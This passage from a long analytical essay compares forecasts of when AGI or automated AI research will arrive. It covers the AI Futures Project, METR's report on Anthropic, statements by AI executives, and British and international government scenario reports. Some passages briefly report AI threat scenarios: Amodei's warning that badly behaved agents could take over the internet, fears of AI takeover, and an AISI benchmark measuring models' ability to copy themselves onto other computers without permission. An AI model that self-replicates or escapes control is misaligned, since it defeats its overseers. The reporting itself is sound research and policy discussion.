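| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the arbitrary choice of target matters less here than it did with time horizons. The estimate of how much AI helps engineers today matters much more, and the evidence on that was poor. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier.

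If those staff estimates were right, the part above 1 had grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo adjusted for an Anthropic model that was unusually good for its release date, which gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. He then lengthened it to five months, the figure used in the formula, because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought progress was slower.

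The project also built a version based on revenue. AI companies' revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points that their models gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors concede that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views. Agreement from other models also adds little support. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions one by a METR researcher, but it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's own.

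Overall, the project's dates became only slightly earlier in August, but the authors also changed what the dates meant. They had previously implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns. From August, every date was conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. An author who had been allowing for regulation could now give an earlier date without becoming more optimistic about the technology.

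### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Its central estimate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, mostly because of AI itself.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030, so Lifland moved further. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had been more than two years apart.

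Their reasoning starts from METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The part due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The project calculated that this 1.7-fold speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, it had judged that the real world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and AI's contribution to software research was one of the measures that lagged most. The size of the change reflects how little anyone had known about the speed-up as much as what happened inside Anthropic.

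The same quantity had also made the project's dates later in December 2025, when the project lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. METR's estimate suggested that this change had been wrong, so in November the main reason for a later date no longer held. This is a better reason to change a forecast than a new guess about the required time horizon. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, the part due to AI is only 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi.

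The 2027 date is for AI that can take over AI research. For top-expert-dominating AI, the milestone closest to AGI, the authors gave chances from 35% to 65% that it would arrive before 2028, so only some of them had a median AGI date in 2027. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. By the end of the month, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research in 2027 only "slightly more likely than not".

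Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, reached a similar view without a timeline model. He told Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. That isn't a median date, but if the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. Christiano didn't claim that the yearly chance would be constant, and he expects research to accelerate.

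In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could settle the related question of how likely an AI takeover is, so any estimate is subjective. The METR report was one of two things that changed his mind about the pace of AI. The other, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), was how well AI now did at research in mathematics and computer science. Christiano added that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress, and that this was already true a year earlier.

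BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He argues that machine learning research could see a similar jump. He concedes that machine learning is messier and more limited by a shortage of computing power, but companies also put far more effort into automating it. A proof needs little more than checking, whereas testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on expensive hardware, so the comparison is stronger evidence for faster progress than for any particular date.

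Patel moved his forecast earlier too. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports his prediction that AI will match or surpass the top human experts in every field by 2030. He gave no probability, so his date can't be compared exactly with a median, but it is noticeably later than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

These revisions are not independent, and counting each as separate confirmation would give the METR report far too much weight. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both cite it, and Cotra, who said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, now works at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites her marriage to Christiano as an example of how small this circle is. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already bringing his dates forward when he heard Christiano's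 interview, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it added "further fuel".

### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Some people who also expect dramatic progress think the November revisions went too far. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought the METR report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. On that view, forecasters who made a large change in November should have made much of it months earlier, and some were now overcorrecting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

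Outsiders also cannot check the report's most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra asked for more and better evidence. The magazine describes the fear of a government overthrow within six months as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom still expect the greatest risks in a few years.

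The writer Ramez Naam objects to the kind of evidence these models use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas most real work is messier. He compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had predicted.

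Naam's comparison is directly relevant because METR's 1.9 also comes from benchmark scores. However, he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, while METR's report was only about Anthropic. The two companies may have progressed at different speeds. AI could also speed up AI research a great deal while failing at many long tasks, if researchers give it the parts it does well. Naam's data are a strong reason to doubt forecasts based on time horizons, but a weaker one to doubt those based on how much faster the whole company is working.

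Revenue growth also suggests slower progress. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled. The AI Futures Project had been using revenue as one of three ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, and it had expected revenue growth to slow somewhat. A larger slowdown would push its revenue-based forecast later.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He explained why in a conversation with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree mainly about what happens when AI researchers improve but the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. An explosion in capabilities would require AI to keep finding ways to use the same resources far more efficiently, with each improvement making the next one easier, until ten years of progress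 fit into perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is too weak. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He expects current weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data AI needs to learn something new, to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

These forecasters' medians make them look further apart than they are. If AGI can arrive either through a rapid feedback loop before 2029 or through slower progress around 2040, a forecaster who gives the feedback loop a 55% chance has a median before 2029, while one who gives it 20% has a median near 2040. Yet both take the early date seriously, and they may agree about everything that happens on the slower path. When Patel asked how likely AI was to surpass every human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil said about 20%,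 and both agreed that this was not a huge difference. For the same reason, a modest change in the probability a forecaster gives the feedback loop can move their median by a decade.

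## Company executives: changed dates and changed definitions

Between 2024 and early 2026, two of the four best-known AI executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, each moved their AGI dates later by a year or two. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind stayed close to 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI named earlier years than he had in 2023, but for a different milestone almost every time. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development because AI was improving too quickly, and the other three supported him, so the later dates don't mean that the executives had stopped expecting fast progress.

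### What they said and when

Most of the years below are dates that the executives took seriously, not medians.

Amodei made his statements in essays and in two interviews with Dwarkesh Patel, in August 2023 and February 2026. The blog gu-log (2026) paraphrases the odds he gave in the second interview. Amodei's entries for January and June 2026 come from *the adolescence of technology* (2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Altman's entries come from two blog posts, a Bloomberg interview and an October 2025 livestream. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the livestream. Hassabis spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* event, a press briefing in London and the World Economic Forum in Davos. Musk made his predictions at the launch of xAI, in a post on X and at Davos.

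| Speaker and date | What he said | Milestone | Date implied | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Conceivable within ten years | AI that exceeds experts in most fields | By 2033 | Up to 10 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Possible in a few thousand days | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2032, if "a few" means two or three | 5.5 to 8 |
| Altman, January 2025 | Probably during Donald Trump's term | AGI | By January 2029 | Up to 4 |
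| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible that by September of next year" | Intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | 0.9 |
| Altman, October 2025 | "by March 2028, we have a legitimate AI researcher" | AI researcher | March 2028 | 2.4 |
| Amodei, August 2023 | "could happen in two or three years" | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025 to 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | 1 or more |
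| Amodei, February 2025 | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 to 2027 | 1 to 3 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | 2027 to 2028 at the earliest | 1 to 2 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | One to three years, at roughly even odds; 90% within ten years | A "country of geniuses" | 2027 to 2029 | 1 to 3 |
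| Amodei, June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Powerful AI | 2027 to 2028 | 1 to 2 |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | A few years, perhaps within a decade | AGI | By 2033 | Up to 10 |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | Five to ten years | AGI | 2030 to 2035 | 5 to 10 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 | About 5 |
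| Musk, July 2023 | Five or six years | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2029 | 5 to 6 |
| Musk, March 2024 | Probably next year | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | 1 to 2 |
| Musk, January 2026 | Perhaps this year, no later than next | AI smarter than any human | 2026 to 2027 | 1 to 2 |

(Scaling laws are the regular patterns by which models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data.)

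Only Hassabis's 2026 statement can be read as a plain median. Amodei's "even odds" come close, but they apply to a range of years. Altman's "conceivable" in 2023 and "probably" in 2025 express different degrees of confidence, so the four-year gap between the AGI dates he gave exaggerates how far he moved, or at least isn't a reliable measure of it.

In January 2025, 80,000 Hours summed up the company leaders' estimates as two to five years, or 2027 to 2030, and judged that they had recently shortened. A year later, the dates from Musk, Amodei and Hassabis ran from the end of 2026 to 2030, so as a group they had hardly moved.

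### Dates that slipped

Musk's case is the clearest. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he expected nearly the same thing in 2026 or 2027. His date moved one or two years later in 22 months, so it remained about as far away as before. From 2015 onwards, he also repeatedly said that self-driving cars were about a year away.

Amodei's 2023 and 2025 forecasts described different systems, although critics have accused him of the same habit. In August 2023, Patel asked him about something roughly human-level, and he said "two or three years" for a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In February 2025 he gave a period ending two or three years ahead for something that could do the work of a whole country of brilliant people.

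A fairer comparison uses his two statements about the "country of geniuses". In February 2025 he thought it possible by 2026 or 2027, and in February 2026 his best guess was that it was one to three years away, or 2027 to 2029. Over that year, the early end of his range moved one year later and the late end moved two. The passing of a year would by itself justify part of that delay.

The outer limit of the forecast changed more. Amodei had said "almost certainly no later than 2030", but a year later he put the chance at 90% within ten years, by 2036. Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), in one summary, describes him as near-certain by 2035. If we take his even odds to mean a 50% chance by February 2029 and spread the next 40 percentage points evenly over the following seven years, the chance that it would come after 2030 was about 40%. The true figure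 could be lower if he expected most of that probability to fall soon after 2029, but it can't be below the 10% he left for after 2036. Either he had become less sure, or he had used "almost certainly" loosely.

Amodei does not describe this as a change of view. He told Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected over the previous three years, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He said models had advanced from the level of a good high-school student to that of a good college student and were starting to do PhD-level and professional work. They had gone further in programming, which he said he might not have predicted. A margin of a year or two is reasonable for a forecast made decades in advance, but Amodei was forecasting only a year or two ahead.

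News reports can also make a forecast seem to have moved later than it did. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be "considerably further out". Semafor reported that it could be two years away. A reader comparing that report with his 2024 remark about 2026 would conclude that his date had moved two years later, when the early end of his range had moved about one year.

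### "Powerful AI" and the trouble with "AGI"

Amodei began to favour the term "powerful AI" in 2024 because he found "AGI" imprecise and too tied to science fiction. He also set a harder test for the new term than the one he had used in 2023. In his January 2026 essay, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appearing in about 2027. To meet that test, a company would need a model that capable and enough computing power to run it on an enormous scale.

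This redefinition hides some movement toward earlier dates. If Amodei had kept his 2023 milestone, many people would say that AI had already reached it, roughly on his schedule. He replaced it with "powerful AI", a much more demanding goal, and still named a date only a few years away, so he did not protect his forecast by choosing an easier goal.

Altman's change is harder to defend. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term about to begin. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because people define it in different ways. He was right about the definitions, but he already knew about them when he made the prediction. By doubting the term without offering a replacement, he made his forecast difficult to score. OpenAI still uses the term, and opened a September 2026 statement on its research with the hope that AGI would benefit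 all of humanity.

Both men had reasonable grounds to complain about the term "AGI", but only Amodei's change made his prediction clearer.

### OpenAI's intern and its automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman gave dates for goals narrower than AGI. OpenAI thought it could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget.

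Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the difference between the intern and the researcher in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. People could give the intern tasks that would take a person a few days. The researcher would be a system of many agents working independently on complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even economics and politics, while people set the goals. At the time, Pachocki let AI spend a weekend on experiments that had once taken him a week to code, but he would not yet let it design a complex system.

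On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Three weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's developer conference, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

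So OpenAI kept to its date, but how much it had achieved by then is less clear, because the company set the test, took the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that agents rarely did high-level planning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* points out that people still had to intervene in more than half of the tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own in October.

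Interns are expected to need supervision, so these results do not contradict the announcement. If agents fail most tasks that take up to a day, they presumably need help with most of the longer ones. But OpenAI's definition does not require a minimum success rate on tasks lasting several days, so the company is more likely to meet its deadline than if it had set one.

OpenAI has also kept the second date so far, repeating March 2028 in both March and September 2026, but its description of the researcher has changed. Pachocki's version covered several sciences and politics. In September, OpenAI said it was aiming for a system that would work under human supervision on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The two descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI could build the narrower system first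 and extend it later. But anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 will need to know which description to use.

These are also targets, which OpenAI can move staff and computing power to meet. Success would therefore be weaker evidence of Altman's judgement as a forecaster than a correct prediction about the rest of the industry. The narrower goals do not imply a later date for AGI. The March 2028 target falls ten months before the end of the presidential term in which Altman had said AGI would probably arrive, so the automated researcher could be a step toward it.

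### Faster progress and the call to slow down

By 2026 the executives no longer seemed to be softening their claims about AGI, as they could seem to be in 2025. Musk's 2025 deadline was passing then, Altman had doubts about the word "AGI", and Amodei's "as early as 2026" was starting to look too early. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "everything is happening faster".

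The other three executives endorsed his call in varying detail. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not count as support for the full plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also lists Hassabis as a supporter.

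Amodei's request is easy to mistake for a later forecast. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to make them much safer. The year or two is the difference between two possible futures:

date with a slowdown = date without a slowdown + delay

Suppose an executive expects powerful AI in 2029 if nobody slows down. He then sees faster progress and changes that date to 2027, but he also comes to expect a one-year slowdown. His overall forecast is now 2028, only one year earlier than before, although he thinks the technology is two years ahead of what he had expected. If he hoped for a slowdown but did not expect one, his forecast would be 2027.

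Eli Lifland's 2027 date assumes that nobody slows down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then slowing development for many years. He doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need, rather than how much they will have if they do nothing.

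Anthropic's promised slowdown is too small to change most forecasts by much. The company will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. It will also delay its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

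Häggström calls the shorter wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic needs only six more generations of models to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" Amodei asked for. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

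Amodei now wants a slowdown, though he still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. His change of mind offers some indirect evidence about his dates, because it implies that he thinks critical capabilities are much closer now than they were then. It does not indicate a specific year, so it cannot replace an updated date in the table.

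### Investors, recruits and unreleased models

Executives have reasons to name early dates whether or not they believe them. Investors will pay more for a company that might soon automate most office work, and talented researchers want to work at the company about to build AGI. OpenAI's ambitions were attracting money well before ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world*, published in 2020, observed that the story of a company guiding AGI safely into the world "plays well with investors and the media", and that Microsoft had recently invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

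Some commentators now view warnings with the same suspicion. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing, and xAI had raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India. Alberto mentions that some saw the essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but prefers to take Amodei at his word. Quartz had read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement". OpenAI's incentives were a little different then, since, as Constantin reports, Altman said he had no timeline for a listing.

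Anthropic's share price does not support the argument that calling for a slowdown proves sincerity because it should cost the company money. The shares had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before Amodei announced the waiting period, and rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading cannot show why investors were buying, but it suggests that they did not see the announcement as a serious sacrifice.

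The recruitment incentive may apply to Anthropic's warnings as well as its optimistic forecasts. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise such practices to seem a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people. In either case, talking about the dangers of imminent AI can help Anthropic hire.

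We can partly test for exaggeration by comparing executives' public predictions with what their companies told investors. News reports in early 2025 put Anthropic's projected revenue for 2027 at as much as $34.5 billion, and OpenAI's for 2029 at $100 billion to $120 billion. Both figures were less than Microsoft was already earning, and they look modest for companies about to create a country of geniuses. This might mean that the executives did not believe their own dates, but revenue can also lag behind capability, and OpenAI may have left out higher figures because investors would not have believed them. By July 2026 the two companies' combined annualised revenue had passed $100 billion, years earlier than the projections implied, so in this case the investor projections were less accurate than the public predictions.

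People inside these companies also seem to have sincerely expected AGI early. OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when it would arrive, mostly for fun. In 2020 half of them thought it likely by 2035, according to MIT Technology Review. The dates on Metaculus at the time were roughly 15 and 35 years later. Deliberate hype is unlikely to explain the difference, since a casual staff vote is a poor way to impress investors. Selection is a better explanation, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to join or found a company that is trying to build it. This can make a group's dates too early even if every member is honest.

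The main argument for listening to executives anyway is that they see AI systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours also says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they were too optimistic in the past. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting his market position and describes him as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to say what is coming. In January 2026, Amodei cited the models Anthropic would have in the next few months as a reason to expect rapid progress.

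Early access to models is most useful for forecasting the next few months. If an executive sees a model six months before the public does, outsiders should be able to learn the same thing from it once it is released, and any disagreement based on that model should then disappear. An insider's advantage lasts longer if he can see that the rate of progress has changed. METR's November 2026 report gave outsiders evidence of such a change at Anthropic, but only from October 2025 onwards, so it cannot explain why executives in 2023 were already naming dates decades earlier than most outsiders' dates.

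## Government and intergovernmental reports

Official reports now treat human-level AI by about 2030 as plausible enough to plan for. The main ones give it no probability, so they have no median date to move. The clearest change is in Britain, where government scientists in 2023 placed AGI at the far end of the outcomes they considered for 2030. By June 2026, they thought AI could match most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 if progress simply continued. The International AI Safety Report has changed much less, because its first edition in 2024 already allowed for anything from a slowdown to extremely rapid progress.

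### Scenarios in place of dates

Governments commission these reports to prepare policy, and a median date is of limited use for that. A minister who believed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 would still need one plan for its arrival in 2029 and another for its arrival in 2050. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) therefore describes five futures that British departments can use to test their policies, without estimating how likely each one is.

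Such a report can still move toward an earlier date by adding a fast scenario, treating an existing one as more central, or attaching a nearer year to it. But the share of scenarios that are fast is a poor measure of how likely experts think fast progress is. For its first set, the office combined five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, and experts then voted on a shortlist of 13 to choose the five most diverse and interesting. Two fast scenarios among those five would not mean the experts gave fast progress a 40% chance.

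The scenarios also assume no new action by the British government. This matters a good deal for what they imply about British jobs, but less for when AGI arrives, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

### The British papers of autumn 2023

The British government prepared three papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first, a discussion paper titled *Frontier AI* (2023), did not take a side on timing. According to a passage quoted in *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*, some experts believed that highly capable general-purpose agents might arrive soon, while others doubted that they would ever be possible. The reviewers included Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the government stated that the paper represented neither their views nor its own policy.

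The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), was more definite about the short term. It predicted that models would probably become more capable and that the few companies with enough resources would build them. Like the first paper, it carried a notice that it was not government policy.

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, universities and government for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). Many of the experts doubted that AGI would come soon, or that it could come without new model designs. Others, "including some who build current Frontier Models", were more optimistic. British officials had therefore already noticed in 2023 the gap between company insiders and other experts.

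The government also planned for the insiders' view. Two of its five scenarios for 2030 reached "Initial AGI", the top level of its capability scale, at which AI could act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. Metaculus users' median date for general AI was then 2031, and published researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. The two scenarios were therefore about as early as the Metaculus median, the earliest from a large group of independent forecasters.

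Officials built the report's scenarios in 2023 and dated the report January 2024, but the office gives April 2025 as the publication date. A reader who goes by the publication date would think the changes in the 2026 edition took one year instead of nearly three.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech to launch the papers. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, he planned to promise to address people's fears about AI "head on". A prime minister's speech can set policy, which the papers expressly did not do, but it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

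### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for an international review of the science. The interim edition, published in May 2024, reported that some experts considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The first full edition, published in January 2025, again reported that experts disagreed about whether to expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

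The leaders of that edition published two "Key Updates", in October and November 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The updates are better evidence that the leaders had underestimated how fast AI was changing than any sentence about 2030, because they had to abandon their own publication schedule.

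The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Its main statement on pace, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, is that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". Possible causes of a slowdown include a shortage of data or energy. The report has included the fast outcome since 2024, and the 2026 edition kept the slow one.

The range is so wide partly because current abilities are uneven. According to a summary reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from simple mistakes in long tasks. Someone who extrapolates from the strongest skills will expect human-level AI much sooner than someone who waits for the weakest to catch up.

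Governments sponsored the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) without endorsing its findings. According to the report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts led by Bengio had full control of the content. Australia's government, which had a representative on the panel, describes the report in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* as a synthesis of evidence that makes no specific policy recommendations. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), goes further and calls it an "internationally shared" assessment, which could suggest that governments had agreed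 to it line by line.

On the same day, the OECD published its own study of the question, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines the level of AI in each with a trial version of the OECD's capability indicators, which is more precise than describing progress only as "rapid" or "slow".

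These four possibilities closely resemble the Safety Report's, but the two sets are not independent. The OECD paper contributed to the Safety Report, according to a summary on the OECD's page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Pathak (2026), in the newspaper opinion piece *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, reports that the experts behind the OECD paper had little confidence in their ability to predict AI's path.

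### Britain's scenarios in 2026

The British scenarios allow a closer comparison because the same office used the same method for both sets. It published the second set on 15 June 2026, with help from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and technology department. Neither set is a statement of policy.

| | Built in 2023 | Published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the capability scale | AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, under human oversight | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones |
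| Top of the capability scale | "Initial AGI" that acts without human input, including in the physical world, and improves itself | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and produces breakthrough insights |
| Scenarios at the bottom | One of five | Two of five |
| Scenarios at the top | Two of five | One of five |

The scale has changed, so the apparent rise in officials' scepticism in the last two rows may not be real. The Government Office for Science says that even the lowest score means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. In its slowest scenario, "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. In the slowest scenario of 2023, AI had only "improved somewhat since the early 2020s". The office also merged its two most advanced scenarios because they overlapped, so having fewer of them does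 not indicate a loss of confidence.

The more important change is in the middle of the range. If progress continues at its current pace, by 2030 AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance "across most cognitive tasks", almost the same words it used in 2023. By that definition, AGI has gone from the extreme outcome to roughly what current trends would produce.

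But the office does not call the middle outcome AGI, and elsewhere in the report it defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can do *any* cognitive task a person can. The middle outcome also falls short of the "Initial AGI" of 2023, because people still set the direction and robots remain uncommon outside industry. So the office has moved its expectations for continued progress much closer to AGI, but it does not clearly predict AGI by 2030.

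Both sets of scenarios look ahead to 2030, which hides some of the change. The fast scenarios of 2023 had six to seven years to come true. In the 2026 version, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards, less than three years after publication. Officials kept the fast scenario and made its AI more capable, although the approaching deadline would have been a reason to drop it if they had seen no sign of faster progress.

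The office also says AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers can scale up current techniques fast enough. This might happen if they find good ways to reward models for work that is hard to check, or if skills that models learn on easily checked tasks carry over to such work. The office says AGI could arrive well after 2030 if current model designs have fundamental limits and AI needs a new approach. Independent forecasters disagree about largely the same questions.

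The Department of Health and Social Care gave the faster scenarios more weight when it adapted the set for its own planning. It assumed highly capable AI and used only the three scenarios that include it. The department wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI, so its choice is not a forecast. Still, its planners no longer considered a slowdown in AI progress one of the most useful scenarios to test.

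### What the official reports rest on

AISI relies most directly on measurements and tests leading models itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) concludes that the trend may plausibly lead to widely acknowledged AGI "in the coming years". This is a stronger official statement than those of 2023, because a government body is giving its own judgement instead of reporting that experts disagree. It is still cautious, since it says only that this may plausibly happen and sets no deadline.

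Tests of current models also cannot show when AGI will arrive by themselves. One of AISI's benchmarks measures the skills a system would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Models do best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggle with the later ones. AISI says several of these abilities are improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Estimating an AGI date from those results requires assumptions about how long the improvement will last and whether it carries over to the real world.

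The Government Office for Science used a wider mix of evidence: workshops, outside reviewers and published research, including the Safety Report, the OECD paper and METR's time horizons. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was one of the Office's 16 named outside reviewers. Because the three sets of scenarios from 2026 share sources and people, they are much weaker evidence that fast progress is plausible than three independent sets would be.

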